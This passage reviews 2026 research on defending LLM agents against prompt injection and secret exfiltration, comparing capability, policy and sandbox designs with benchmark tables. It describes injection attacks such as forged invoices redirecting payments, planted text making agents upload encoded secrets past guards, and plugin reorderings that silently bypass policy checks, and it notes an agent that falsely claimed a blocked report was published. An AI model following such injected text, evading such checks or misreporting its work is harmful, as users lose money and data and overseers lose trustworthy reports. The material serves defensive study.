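Odersky and colleagues tested the protection on a software project with a directory of secrets. They paired 12 legitimate tasks with 10 injection attacks, and added 11 tasks in which the user asked for secrets directly or posed as someone with authority. They ran each test once with the secrets wrapped and once with them as plain text. The table gives the share of tests in which no secret appeared in the agent's output.

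| Model and tests | Wrapped | Plain text |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, injections (120) | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, malicious users (11) | 100% | 81.8% |
| MiniMax M2.5, injections (120) | 100% | 97.5% |
| MiniMax M2.5, malicious users (11) | 100% | 27.3% |

The plain-text column shows roughly what would happen if a host failed to list the secrets directory as classified. Even if the compiler worked exactly as before, the outcome would depend on the model. With MiniMax M2.5, 8 of the 11 malicious users got the secrets.

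In 1,926 AgentDojo trials across two other models, one attack succeeded. The user had asked the agent to book one hotel, and the attacker had planted a recommendation for another in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews in full, including the recommendation. Odersky and colleagues attribute the recorded success to the benchmark's scoring, which checks for a string, because their policy allows public reviews to reach the user. That seems fair, although a travel company that didn't want to show its customers planted advertising would call this a gap in the policy.

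Writing typed programs does little harm to agents' ordinary performance. On a customer-service benchmark, agents that wrote Scala scored 0.8 to 3.7 percentage points higher than the same models using standard tool calls. On a set of real software issues, one model's score dropped from 43.3% to 41.7%.

Some of the safety argument still depends on people. Agent code must compile in a "safe mode" that forbids features, such as unchecked casts, that could prevent the compiler from tracking a capability. Library code sometimes needs those features, so a programmer can exempt a library module by marking it `@assumeSafe`. The paper's example is a cache that stores a function's results. The cache changes a hidden variable, which pure code may not do, but this is harmless if the variable holds only earlier results and the function always returns the same result for the same input. The programmer has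 to establish both facts, by hand or by formal proof. If a programmer put the same mark on a logging module that hid its access to a file, an agent's program could log classified text and still compile.

People also set the permissions. In LACUNA, the agent's permissions are whatever is in scope where the surrounding program calls the model. A developer who makes that call in a function with a network handle in scope grants the agent network access, possibly without noticing that this is a security decision.

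### Signed limits on delegation

Agents increasingly start other agents to do part of a job, and each new agent needs some authority of its own. *AGENTKERNEL* (Zou, Guo et al., 2026) proposes a trusted layer, the kernel, that controls how authority passes down. Every agent has a signed identity card that sets the limit on what it may ever do. When an agent starts a child, the kernel verifies that the child's permissions are a subset of the parent's before it signs the child's card. Authority can therefore shrink but not grow as it passes from agent to agent, a property called attenuation. The child's card also expires no later than the parent's, and revoking the parent's card revokes those of all its descendants.

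The same rule applies to the people who configure an agent. The developer sets a maximum, the operator grants some of it, and the kernel may restrict it further in context. The agent gets only what all of them allow:

S_eff = S_dev ∩ S_ops ∩ S_ctx.

Zou and colleagues argue that systems based only on a policy engine "fail open". If the policy is too permissive, the engine silently grants too much and cannot independently detect the mistake, because the policy is the only authority. They say that signed limits reverse this.

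They are right about the later stages. If a developer signs a calendar agent for calendar access only and a careless operator then grants it every tool, the agent still gets only the calendar. An ordinary policy engine can also limit an agent to what both sets of rules allow, but the signature stops an operator from widening the developer's limit.

The argument doesn't work for the first stage. An unwanted action gets through exactly when every stage allows it:

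S_eff \ I = (S_dev \ I) ∩ (S_ops \ I) ∩ (S_ctx \ I).

If the developer's limit is too broad and the later stages don't narrow it, the excess passes down the whole chain with a valid signature at every step. The signatures prove who set each limit and that nobody has widened it since, but not that the limit was right. Like the policy engine, AgentKernel has no independent check at the top of the chain, so it also fails open there.

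The extra stages help more if their authors decide independently. Suppose each of three authors wrongly leaves in a particular permission one time in ten. The permission gets through all three stages one time in a thousand if they decide independently, but one time in ten if the second and third copy the first. Independent review also blocks more wanted actions, because an action needs approval from every stage. If each author independently leaves out a particular wanted action one time in ten, the agent loses it 27% of the time.

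Zou and colleagues acknowledge that they have not addressed who writes an agent's limits or how to check a tool's declared permissions against what the tool does. The paper reports no measurements of security or speed and leaves formal proofs to later work.

### Deciding which arguments to trust

A subset rule can limit an agent to making payments, but an attacker with a fake invoice needs only one payment to the wrong account. *AGENTCAP* (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) addresses this by checking where the account number came from.

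In AgentCap, the agent has no standing permission to use a tool. It proposes a call and declares an intent, and a policy engine either refuses or issues a signed token for that action. In the paper's banking policy, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call, and the agent must already hold a balance-reading token. The policy author also lists the sensitive arguments and marks which sources may justify them. The user's request and selected fields from the host's own application are trusted, but free text from documents is not. The engine therefore refuses a payment if the payee's account number appears only in untrusted text, but can allow it if the user also gave the number.

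This comes close to checking whose authority lies behind a particular choice, which the operating system in Hardy's story never did. The result depends on the policy author's markings. The payment rule in the paper protects the recipient but not the amount, so an injected document could raise a payment to a genuine supplier without failing this check. The problem is harder when a new supplier's invoice is the only source of the account number. The policy author can mark invoices as trusted, which lets a forged invoice determine the payee, or leave them untrusted, which stops the agent from paying new suppliers.

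The tests used AgentDojo and InjecAgent, a second benchmark with 1,054 injection cases. Each figure comes from a single run.

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded, without → with AgentCap | User tasks completed under attack, without → with AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.63% → 5.09% | 73.61% → 74.88% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.23% → 0.00% | 75.68% → 75.04% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.24% → 8.63% | 74.10% → 62.24% |
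| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 11.95% → 0.00% | 72.96% → 65.37% |

Some of the attacks that still worked against GPT-4o only required the agent to say something, which a gate on tools can't prevent. Others used an argument that the policy did not protect, or brought in a protected value through a field that nobody had labelled. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao call these policy gaps rather than enforcement failures.

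They also froze the policies before the tests, so GPT-5.4 ran under policies with the same gaps. Its zeros therefore don't show that the policies were sound. The attacks that could have used the gaps most likely failed because the newer model didn't follow them. The policy writers also had an advantage over a real host because they could read the benchmark's list of user tasks before writing the rules.

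A harmless-looking number can also make a policy block too much. By default, an agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and each refused call multiplies the score by 0.7. The banking rule requires a score of at least 0.8 to send money, so a single refusal lowers the score to 0.56 and stops all payments. Each normal outcome raises the score by only 1% of its distance from 1, so recovery takes about 80 of them. An attacker who can provoke one refused call could keep a company from paying its bills for some time.

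AgentCap's analyser checks for conflicts between rules before deployment. In a customer-service policy, it found that no agent could delete a customer record, because the rule required permissions that clashed with the ones it excluded. The analyser can also report whether one session could have both access to sensitive data and a channel to the outside. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao say that these tools can't make up for a source that the policy author wrongly trusted.

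### A registry of recipients

*Agent libOS* separates permission to act from permission to send particular data to a particular recipient. An agent that may push code to a repository still can't push a secret there unless the repository is cleared to receive it. The host's registry sets each recipient's level of trust and the most sensitive data it may receive. A model can't make an address trusted by saying so in a tool call. Human approval can't replace a missing capability either.

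By default, unlisted recipients can receive data of normal sensitivity. If the host never labels a confidential file as sensitive, the registry won't stop the agent from sending that file to any address it has a capability to reach.

Ambient authority can also return through a general-purpose tool. The runtime gives agents narrow Git operations on one repository and doesn't let them choose an arbitrary web address. But if the host separately lets the agent run an interpreter, a program inside it can start Git with all the authority of the host's user account. TACIT has the same weakness with external commands, for which the compiler's guarantee is no stronger than the list of allowed commands. AgentKernel's guarantees likewise assume that the agent has no credentials outside the kernel's control.

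In a test suite of 33 scripted tasks, *Agent libOS* recorded no unauthorised effects and no false denials (0 of 119 for each). In a separate test with a real model, all 12 runs of its main workflows were safe and completed the job. The scripted tasks came with lists of allowed and forbidden effects, so those results show that the runtime follows a correct list when it has one, but a real host has to write that list itself.

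## Experiments that keep the architecture and change the policy

Most tests so far compare a protected agent with an unprotected one, so the architecture and the policy change together. Running one agent design under several policies separates their effects, but researchers must then choose the policies, which some prefer to avoid. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested an agent design called CaMeL with no policy. They explained that any real policy would be an arbitrary choice among many and that their results would depend on it.

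### How CaMeL divides the work

CaMeL uses two language models. The planning model sees the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a Python program to carry out the request. It never sees what the tools return. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as a date or a summary, a quarantined model without tools reads the text, as in FIDES. An interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from, and checks the host's policy before each tool call.

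Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise meeting notes and send the summary to a colleague. The program fetches the notes, gets a summary from the quarantined model, and sends it. If the notes contain an injected instruction to email a stranger, the agent doesn't follow it, because the program has no such step. The injection can still change the summary's text. If the program also looked up the colleague's address in the notes, the injection could change the address too.

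The architecture fixes which steps can run, and the policy controls what data may go into them. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the architecture's guarantee control-flow integrity. When the policy is empty, this guarantee is all that remains of CaMeL's security, and P contains every call the program could make, with any data in it.

### CaMeL with its policy off and on

Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL both ways in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*. They used it as a comparison for RANDORI, an agent they wrote in the paper's LLMbda calculus, the formal language for agents mentioned earlier. The tests come from AgentDojo's banking setting, which has 16 user tasks and 9 injection attacks. They planned three runs of each task without an attack (48 runs) and three of each of the 144 combinations of task and attack (432 runs).

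They also sorted the 144 combinations by what the attacker needs:

- **Out-of-plan attacks (97).** The attack needs a tool call or file read that a program for the user's task would never contain. For example, the user asks for a summary of recent transactions and the injection asks for a transfer. The agent writes its program before it reads the injection, so the program has no transfer step, and the attack should fail under any policy.
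- **In-plan attacks (47).** The program already contains the steps the attack needs. If the user asks the agent to pay a bill, for example, the attacker only has to change the payee.

The policy should matter mainly for the 47 in-plan combinations. The last two columns of the table show the number of attacks that *failed*, out of the runs that finished.

| Agent | Model | Tasks completed, no attack | Out-of-plan attacks resisted | In-plan attacks resisted |
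|---|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policy off | GPT-5.2 | 32/48 | 98/99 | 141/141 |
| CaMeL, policy off | MiMo-v2.5 | 34/48 | 240/241 | 138/141 |
| CaMeL, policy on | GPT-5.2 | 18/48 | 97/97 | 134/134 |
| CaMeL, policy on | MiMo-v2.5 | 18/48 | 216/216 | 141/141 |
| RANDORI | GPT-5.2 | 36/48 | 291/291 | 139/141 |
| RANDORI | Qwen3.7-plus | 36/48 | 291/291 | 141/141 |
| RANDORI | MiMo-v2.5 | 31/48 | 291/291 | 141/141 |
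| RANDORI, no endorsement | Qwen3.7-plus | 30/48 | 291/291 | 141/141 |
| RANDORI, no endorsement | MiMo-v2.5 | 26/48 | 291/291 | 141/141 |

The figure 138/141 means that three in-plan attacks succeeded. The caption defines the columns as attacks resisted, and the text reports two successful out-of-plan attacks, which matches 98/99 and 240/241. The figure is easy to misread because the paper's discussion uses it as its example of injections that "get through" when the policy is off.

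Turning the policy on stopped CaMeL from finishing 14 of the 32 runs it had completed with GPT-5.2 and 16 of the 34 it had completed with MiMo-v2.5. Attacks rarely succeeded even without the policy, with only 5 successes in 622 finished attacks, compared with none in 588 when it was on.

With only 16 tasks, each completion rate has a margin of error of ±21 to ±27 percentage points, and many CaMeL runs under attack never finished. Still, utility fell by a similar amount with both models.

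The security figures are much weaker evidence about the policy. A policy that allowed everything scored above 99% on this benchmark, so a careless policy and an excellent one would get almost the same score. A host can conclude from "100% of attacks resisted" in such a test that the system works as a whole, but not that its rules are good.

The architecture worked as designed in both successful out-of-plan attacks. The user had asked the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. The planning model wrote a program that had a branch for each tool and selected among them based on the file's contents. Every step was in the program before the agent opened the file, as the design requires, but the program gave whoever wrote the file access to all the tools.

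### Stronger attacks and a shared policy

Newer models also resist many of AgentDojo's attacks without added defenses, as the AgentCap results suggested. Peters-Gill and colleagues divided AgentDojo's tools among several cooperating agents and ran 949 attacks on each of five models. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and never against GPT-5.5. They warn against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, since adaptive attacks in a large red-teaming competition succeeded against every frontier model tested.

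*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) comes closer to isolating the effect of a policy. In its system, called TypeGuard in the first version of the paper, the agent writes Haskell programs, and a type checker examines each one before it runs, much as TACIT does with Scala. Unlike CaMeL, TypeGuard lets the model look at results and then write more code.

One experiment translated CaMeL's policies for AgentDojo's Slack setting into TypeGuard, at 2 to 6 lines per policy, and ran both systems with GPT-5.4. Turning the policies on reduced the number of tasks completed, out of 21, from 15 to 8 for TypeGuard and from 15 to 7 for CaMeL. The drop was about the same in two quite different architectures under comparable rules, so the rules are the likely cause. With policies on, both systems resisted all 105 combinations of task and attack.

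Zhou and colleagues say many of the tasks were lost because they need data flows "that no secure policy would admit", such as forwarding the contents of an untrusted channel to a user mentioned there. But AgentDojo includes these tasks as legitimate requests, and a real host might well want them done. In the earlier notation, such an action is in the benchmark's I but not in the policy's P. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a production system could ask the user to confirm a blocked action.

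A later version of the paper, which renames the system ELBA, extends the comparison to four models. With policies on, ELBA completed 8 to 10 of the 21 tasks and CaMeL 4 to 6. With policies off, ELBA completed 14 to 18 and CaMeL 13 to 17. The architecture therefore affects how many tasks an agent can complete under a policy. But both systems resisted all 105 attacks in every comparison, with policies on or off. Without policies, ELBA lets a model call tools after reading untrusted text, so those attacks presumably failed because the models themselves ignored the injections.

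The value of the policy became visible only in a separate adversarial evaluation of ELBA, whose attacks were evidently stronger:

| Model | Attacks resisted, policy off → on | Tasks completed, policy off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.8% → 100% | 71.2% → 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 62.6% → 100% | 75.8% → 42.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.5% → 100% | 75.9% → 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.5% → 100% | 67.2% → 40.0% |

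Here the policy stopped between 15% and 42% of attacks and lowered the task completion rate by 23 to 33 percentage points. This is good evidence that the rules cover the goals AgentDojo's attackers pursue, but it doesn't show how well they would work against attackers with other goals.

Like FIDES's zero, the 100% depends on what the researchers counted as harm. AgentDojo's scoring recorded 29 of 2,940 runs as successful attacks because the agent had opened a particular web address. Zhou and colleagues reviewed these runs by hand and removed them because their policy allows an agent to open that address.

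### Exceptions written by the planning model

RANDORI also writes its program before it sees real data. It first practises on a mock bank, where payments do nothing and every file contains the same placeholder text, then writes a final version for the real account. Labels follow every value, and each tool checks them. The tool for sending money, for example, requires a trusted recipient.

The program may also contain endorsements, which are exceptions that treat untrusted data as trusted. The planning model decides where to put them, so a language model writes part of the policy anew for each request. Injected text can't influence this choice because the model makes it before reading anything an attacker could have written. The planner can still endorse too much, and Garby and colleagues acknowledge that nothing prevents this.

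One experiment removed endorsement to test what it contributes. Completed runs fell from 36 to 30 with Qwen3.7-plus and from 31 to 26 with MiMo-v2.5. Three of the 16 tasks require the agent to read a file and then act on it, which is impossible if file contents can never become trusted.

The ablation measured no gain in security because no attack had succeeded against these two models even with endorsement. Both successful attacks on RANDORI occurred with GPT-5.2, for which there are no results without endorsement. Garby and colleagues say that removing endorsement blocks that attack. This follows from the design, since the payment tool would then refuse any recipient taken from a file.

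With its checks on, RANDORI completed almost twice as many runs as CaMeL did with its policy on. The new architecture may not explain the whole difference, because Garby and colleagues made RANDORI's tool policies less strict than CaMeL's to keep their prototype simple. With MiMo-v2.5, RANDORI completed 31 runs with endorsement and 26 without, and CaMeL completed 18. Endorsement therefore accounts for about 5 of RANDORI's 13 extra runs. The less strict policies probably explain some of the other 8, along with differences in prompts and programming language.

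The looser rules also have gaps. As printed, the rule for an immediate payment requires a trusted recipient, but the rule for a scheduled payment requires only a trusted amount. If an attacker could supply the recipient of a scheduled payment, the payment would still satisfy the rule. The researchers proved their security theorems in Lean, a program that checks proofs, and the theorems hold with either rule in place.

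### When the user says to pay as the file says

Both successful attacks on RANDORI involved the same task. The user asks the agent to read a text file and make the payment it describes, but the attacker has replaced the file's contents with a request for a different payment. The agent reads the file, endorses the account number, and pays the attacker.

Labels can't separate the genuine bill from the forged one. Call the genuine payment g and the forged payment f. The host wants g and doesn't want f, so g ∈ I and f ∉ I. Both account numbers came from the same file, so they carry the same label. A policy that looks only at labels must treat them alike:

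g ∈ P if and only if f ∈ P.

AgentCap's policy author faced the same all-or-nothing choice with invoices from new suppliers. A better policy needs information that the label doesn't contain, such as a list of known payees, a signature on the file, or confirmation from the user.

Garby and colleagues describe two ways to restrict endorsement. One prevents the agent from endorsing anything twice, which would stop a chain of exceptions but not this payment, because the agent endorsed the account number only once. The other lets the agent endorse only values from a short fixed list, much like FIDES's yes-or-no answers, so it couldn't endorse a new supplier's account number.

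They argue that the payment is legitimate because the user delegated the decision to the file. An attack of the same kind succeeded in CaMeL's evaluation, and its developers placed it outside their threat model. The argument fairly describes what information-flow control can do, but it is less convincing as an account of what the user wanted. Someone who says "pay the bill in this file" has a particular bill in mind and hasn't agreed to pay whatever bill the file contains when the agent opens it.

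### Faults in the mechanism are a separate problem

The attacks above got through because the plan or the policy permitted them. Garby and colleagues also found places where CaMeL's interpreter can fail to enforce its policy. In the earlier notation, these faults break E ⊆ P rather than P ⊆ I, the relation a bad policy breaks, so rewriting the policy won't fix them.

One fault is that CaMeL misses some dependencies. A program can test a secret and change a public variable only if the test succeeds. CaMeL raises the variable's label if the change happens. Otherwise, the variable stays labelled public, even though its unchanged value reveals the test's result. Researchers have known about this problem since the 1970s. A related fault is that text can be labelled trusted after a program inserts an untrusted value into it.

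CaMeL's error recovery is also flawed. If a program fails, ordinary Python code outside the interpreter starts another attempt without tracking labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt may reveal one bit. Many security proofs permit one leaked bit per run, but repeated attempts can leak a whole secret one bit at a time.

Peters-Gill and colleagues, one of whom also worked on CaMeL, respond to both criticisms. They accept the one about missed dependencies, which also applies to their system, multi-CaMeL, because it extends the same interpreter. Its current implementation therefore may not always provide the protection intended by its design. Multi-CaMeL never retries a failed program, so the retry problem doesn't affect it. They also note that untrusted data can still determine which branch of a plan runs. Control-flow integrity permits this, but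 it would violate noninterference, the stricter property that Garby and colleagues prove for their calculus.

The benchmark didn't expose these faults either. Garby and colleagues found them by studying the interpreter.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found another problem of this kind in systems of several CaMeL agents. An orchestrating agent may summarize data from a database in a request to another agent. The receiving agent treats the whole request as its user's instruction, so its planning model reads the untrusted text directly. In one test, an injection in the database caused a notification agent to add a step that emailed job applicants' details to an outside address. Each agent conformed to the CaMeL design, but the system lacked a check between them. Multi-CaMeL adds one by sending instructions and data separately. On the divided version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate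 fell from 12.9% without CaMeL to 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and to zero with multi-CaMeL.

### A sandbox, a guard and a delivery service

In *Where Agent Defenses Fail*, Singh and Srinivasa (2026) studied simpler controls. Their coding agent works on small software projects, and some of its tasks end with uploading a status report to an approved service. Each project has a configuration file that contains a made-up secret. The agent may read this file but must not send the secret anywhere. The attacker can plant text in material the agent reads, such as a project's contributing guide.

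A guard checks each proposed tool call. It refuses writes to protected files and requests to any service except the approved one. The guard can see the contents of a request but checks only its destination. A sandbox cuts off network access for running tools and makes protected files read-only. Because the sandbox also blocks legitimate uploads, some setups run a delivery service on the host, outside the sandbox, that sends any request the guard has approved.

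The experiment consisted of a pilot of 110 runs and an expanded set of 300, with every task run twice in each of five setups. Harm was counted from the requests the services received and the files that changed, not from the controls' own logs.

| Setup | Pilot: harmful attack runs | Pilot: legitimate tasks completed | Expanded: harmful attack runs | Expanded: legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
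| No controls | 7/14 | 8/8 | 12/36 | 24/24 |
| Guard | 2/14 | 8/8 | 6/36 | 24/24 |
| Sandbox | 0/14 | 6/8 | 0/36 | 12/24 |
| Guard, sandbox and delivery | 2/14 | 8/8 | 4/36 | 24/24 |
| The same, with a check on contents | 0/14 | 8/8 | 2/36 | 24/24 |

The sandbox failed exactly the legitimate tasks that needed an upload. These were one of the four legitimate tasks in the pilot and half of those in the expanded set, so its success rates were 6/8 and 12/24. These rates depend on the mix of tasks and don't estimate how much legitimate work a sandbox would block at a real company.

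The delivery service restored every upload, but it also sent out secrets. Singh and Srinivasa sum up the problem as "destination authorization is not payload authorization". In the attacks that leaked secrets, the agent reads in the planted text that a status report must include the contents of the configuration file. It adds them and addresses the request to the approved service. The guard approves the destination, and the delivery service sends the request.

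P included every request to the approved service, while I included only those without the secret. This gap in the guard's rule did no harm while the sandbox had no network, but it began to matter when the host added a way to deliver reports. A host that adds such a feature therefore has to review the rules whose gaps another control had made harmless.

With the guard alone, the expanded set had four disclosures and two changes to protected files. In the combined setup, the sandbox stopped both file changes but none of the disclosures.

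Completion rates for tasks *under attack* are harder to interpret. They fell from 29/36 with no controls to 23/36 with all of them, but six of the attacked tasks count as complete only if a protected file has changed, so an agent that correctly leaves the file alone fails the task. Excluding runs that hit the ten-step limit, 28 of the 30 failures were of this kind.

### How much the small samples can show

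All these runs used one local model, a compressed version of Gemma with 8 billion parameters, which is much weaker than current frontier models. Singh and Srinivasa wrote the tasks themselves and had used them in earlier experiments. None of the attacks adapted to the defences, and half of the pilot's attack runs did no harm even without controls.

Small samples also make a zero less impressive than it looks. If no harm occurs in n independent runs, the highest harm rate p still compatible with that result at 95% confidence satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so

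p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

This gives 19% for 0/14 and 8% for 0/36. The true uncertainty is larger because the runs were not independent. Each task ran twice, with the model set to give its most likely answer each time.

These limits make the harm rates unreliable but hardly affect the explanation of the disclosures. A rule that ignores the contents of a request will approve sending a secret to an approved address, whichever model writes the request.

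### Changing only the rule about contents

The last two rows of the table use the same components and differ only in the policy. The added check blocks any outgoing request whose body contains a complete line from the configuration file.

In the pilot, this check led to no harm and no lost work, so a host that stopped testing there could reasonably have deployed it. In the expanded set, the agent leaked the secret in both runs of one task by sending only part of the line, which the check missed. The study's protocol included the prediction that a check of this kind would miss a secret in any other form.

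A separate study of 72 runs included an attack in which the agent sends the secret in encoded form. The line check missed it both times. A different rule, which blocked all further web requests and shell commands once the agent had tried to read the secret file, did better on security. This rule is nearly the same as Schneider's example of forbidding any message after a file read, and both can block legitimate work. One legitimate task asked the agent to read the configuration file and then publish a harmless status report, and the rule blocked every attempt. The agent completed 2 of 6 legitimate runs under this rule, compared with 4 of 6 under the line check.

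In the same study, the automatic detector missed three disclosures that the researchers later found by decoding the requests. Two of these had occurred with only the guard in place, so the count of harmful runs for that setup rose from 2 of 6 to 4 of 6.

### Commercial tools and a list of permitted messages

Singh and Srinivasa also tested two products. SafeAgents is a guard with a built-in scanner and a language model as judge, and OpenShell is a sandbox. In one small test, they ran SafeAgents with the scanner off and its standard rules, which don't cover secret contents. It allowed all 32 tool calls, and the secret leaked in both runs of the upload attack, as it did without the guard.

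The next set of 80 runs had the scanner and the judge turned on. With SafeAgents alone, 4 of 8 scored attack runs were harmful. With OpenShell alone, none of 12 were harmful, but the agent completed only 2 of 4 legitimate runs. With both products and a delivery service, the agent completed all 4 legitimate runs, but 2 of 7 scored attack runs were harmful. In those two runs the secret was encoded, and the scanner never referred the request to the judge.

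Another 12 attack runs have no score because the judge failed to return a readable verdict, probably because its output was limited to 256 tokens. If all of them had been harmful, the figures would be 8 of 12 for SafeAgents alone and 7 of 12 for the combination with delivery. The researchers later raised the limit to 2,048 tokens and replayed all 18 requests that had reached the judge. It returned a verdict to block each time.

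Singh and Srinivasa work at Suprep AI Labs, and it is unclear whether the company also makes SafeAgents. If it does, the results at least don't make its product look good. The researchers used their own delivery service and do not claim to have found a vulnerability in either product.

The final experiment replaced the search for secrets with a list of what the agent may send. The delivery service accepted only four exact messages, each containing a fixed public status, some with an encoded copy of a public file attached. The test of this "exact contract" covered one attack and one matching legitimate task, each run twice. The contract blocked both attacks, but it also blocked both legitimate reports. The project's instructions showed a line break as a backslash followed by the letter n, the agent copied those two characters, and the contract required a real line break. After each of the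 four refusals, the agent claimed to have published the report.

A "normalized contract" fixed this. It accepts several ways of writing a line break, then decodes the attachment and requires it to match the public file exactly. In four new runs, both attacks failed and both legitimate reports arrived. The lost work had come from a formatting detail in the rule, not from checking the contents.

The researchers designed the second contract after seeing the first one fail, and tested it on the same pair of tasks. It also works only because the host had the complete text of every acceptable report in advance, so whoever wrote P could write out I. If the agent had to describe the day's work in its own words, nobody could make such a list, and the host would again have to search each report for secrets.

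## Tests of whether released agent frameworks keep the check in place

The proofs and experiments so far mostly assume that the gate stays where its designer put it. In a released framework, the gate is often a plugin that runs alongside other developers' plugins, and the host restarts and reconfigures them all over time. Complete mediation can therefore hold at startup and fail later.

Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Routine Operations Break Architectural Pattern Relationships in LLM Agent Harnesses*, tested whether the check stays in place in five released harnesses: DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Claude Code, Pi and Deep Agents. They read the source code of fourteen independently written plugins, eleven for DeepSeek Harness and three for OpenCode. They then ran matched comparisons, changing one routine operation or one arrangement of components at a time. They call whatever keeps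 a check in its required place the "carrier", which in their cases was either the order in which components run or state that a component has saved.

### A mode switch that moved the policy plugin

DeepSeek Harness passes each tool call along a chain of callbacks, functions that plugins register with the harness. Callbacks run in the order the plugins registered them, and the first to give a final answer ends the chain. The Governance plugin submits calls to the host's policy, and the Tool Approval plugin asks a person to approve them. Tool Approval doesn't pass on an edit after the person answers, so if it runs first, the policy never receives the edit.

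The researchers put the Governance plugin first in the callback chain and ran it in observe mode, which hosts use to calibrate a policy. The policy evaluated the test edit. They then switched Governance to enforce mode, as its documentation describes. To make this change, the harness removes the plugin's callback and registers a new one at the end of the chain, behind Tool Approval. Because of this new position, the policy evaluated none of the five edits the agent proposed next. The policy prohibits one of those edits, but a scripted operator approved it and the file changed.

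The harness gave no sign of this. Both plugins were active, and the plugin manager showed no warning. Governance still blocked a prohibited read, because Tool Approval handled only edits and passed reads down the chain. A host that tested the gate with a read would have concluded that it worked.

Turning Tool Approval off and on again moved it to the end of the chain, and the policy then evaluated all five edits. The next mode switch undid this. Two systems with the same plugins and final settings can therefore check different things, depending on what the host did earlier.

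In all 24 ordinary starts with a recorded order, Tool Approval registered before Governance, so the good order was not the normal one either. The configuration lists Governance first, but judging from the code, each plugin registers when it finishes loading, regardless of its position in the list.

Passing a project's tests doesn't show whether the policy evaluated the agent's actions either. In one task, a live model added a feature to a plugin, and its code passed all 390 of the project's tests. After the switch, the policy evaluated none of the model's 19 attempts to edit files or run commands. In another arrangement, where actions still went through the policy, the model's code passed the same tests and the policy evaluated all 44 attempts.

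### A saved approval that bypassed the reviewer

In OpenCode, a plugin called Permission Reviewer applies the host's policy to requests that still need approval. In four test runs, the operator answered one request with "always", which saved a rule allowing edits to any file. The policy prohibited the next edit, but Permission Reviewer skipped it because the saved rule already allowed it, and the edit took effect. In two control runs where the operator answered "once", Permission Reviewer checked every later edit against the policy. Revoking the saved rule also made the plugin resume these checks.

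The Permission Reviewer plugin reviewed only requests that needed approval, as documented, so a test against its documentation would have found no fault. The mistake was to rely on it for a policy that had to cover every edit. Other designs avoid this problem. For example, the Hookify plugin on Claude Code still checked both test commands after an allow rule was saved, and it blocked a destructive deletion.

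### Three requirements of different strength

Xia and colleagues judged each arrangement against three requirements:

1. No prohibited edit takes effect.
2. The policy decides before any edit executes, and its prohibitions hold.
3. The policy evaluates every edit that the agent proposes, including edits that another component rejects.

A system that meets one requirement also meets any earlier ones, but it may not meet the later ones. In one test, the researchers wrapped a policy check around the step that runs tools, after the plugin chain. The agent proposed six edits. Tool Approval rejected two of them, and the policy evaluated the other four before they could run. No prohibited edit took effect, so the system met the first two requirements, but it failed the third because the policy never received the two rejected edits.

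This failure doesn't matter for preventing harm, but it does matter to a host that uses its policy log to improve the policy. The log would omit the edits that people refused, and the host could probably learn the most from those.

Watching for damage isn't enough to tell these outcomes apart, because a prohibited edit may fail for reasons unrelated to the policy. The researchers' procedure, PatternOps, first separates the pattern's requirements, the behavior promised in each plugin's documentation, and the needs of the particular deployment. For each action, it then joins the records of the proposed call, the person's answer, the policy's decision, and any change to the file. If the policy decision is missing, PatternOps counts a violation only when the records cover every place where the decision could have appeared. Otherwise it labels the result "unsupported", meaning that the evidence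 is inconclusive.

PatternOps shows whether a decision was made, but not whether it was good. The test policy sorted edits by tool and file name, and the researchers knew the right decision for each. A policy with a missing rule would have produced the same pattern of evaluated and unevaluated edits.

### Which repairs held

The table shows how many edits the policy evaluated under different arrangements on DeepSeek Harness. The researchers built all the repairs except those in the second and fourth rows, which use the harness's own features and a published plugin.

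| Arrangement | Edits the policy evaluated | Cost or remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Governance placed before Tool Approval | 1/1 before the switch, 0/5 after | The switch reverses the order |
| Harness asks for approval after all plugins have run | 1/1 before the switch, 5/5 after | Needs read-only mode, so even allowed edits require wider permission |
| Governance always registers at the front | 5/5 after the switch, 5/5 from a fresh start | Untested with a second plugin that does the same |
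| AgentGuard, an approval plugin that passes calls on | 5/5 at the start, 5/5 after the switch | From the code, its own refusals end the chain before the policy |
| Governance changes mode without restarting | 5/5 after the switch, 0/5 from a fresh start | Repairs the switch only |
| Governance packaged as a single module | 1/1 at the start, 0/5 after the switch | Repairs the start only |

A host would have accepted the fifth arrangement if it had tested only the mode switch, and the sixth if it had tested only a fresh start.

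The OpenCode repairs had different drawbacks. One changed Permission Reviewer so that it also reviewed requests a saved rule had allowed. The policy then evaluated all six later edits, but the plugin prompted the operator again even for edits the policy allowed. It also missed an edit that OpenCode's own configuration had already denied, so it failed the third requirement. The other repair, a check placed just before the tool ran, caught that edit as well. But it could not prompt a person at that point, so it refused every edit that needed approval.

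A published plugin called ACP evaluated every edit despite the saved rule and stopped the prohibited one. But when the policy required asking a person, that decision was logged and the edit ran without a new question. A modified version that asked again fixed this but caused more interruptions.

These results come from a few runs on software chosen because it was likely to be informative. The DeepSeek releases were developer previews, and most of the evidence about them comes from one pair of plugins. The study shows that routine operations can remove a check from released software, but it does not measure how often this happens to real users.

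### Labels that disappear when a plugin restarts

A policy can receive every action and still lack the information it needs. Airlock, another DeepSeek Harness plugin, records which material in a conversation came from untrusted sources. The researchers set a rule that an edit had to fail while untrusted material was relevant to it. When they changed only where Airlock writes its log, the plugin restarted and lost its record of the source, and the forbidden edit went through. The information-flow theorems described earlier do not protect against losing these source labels.

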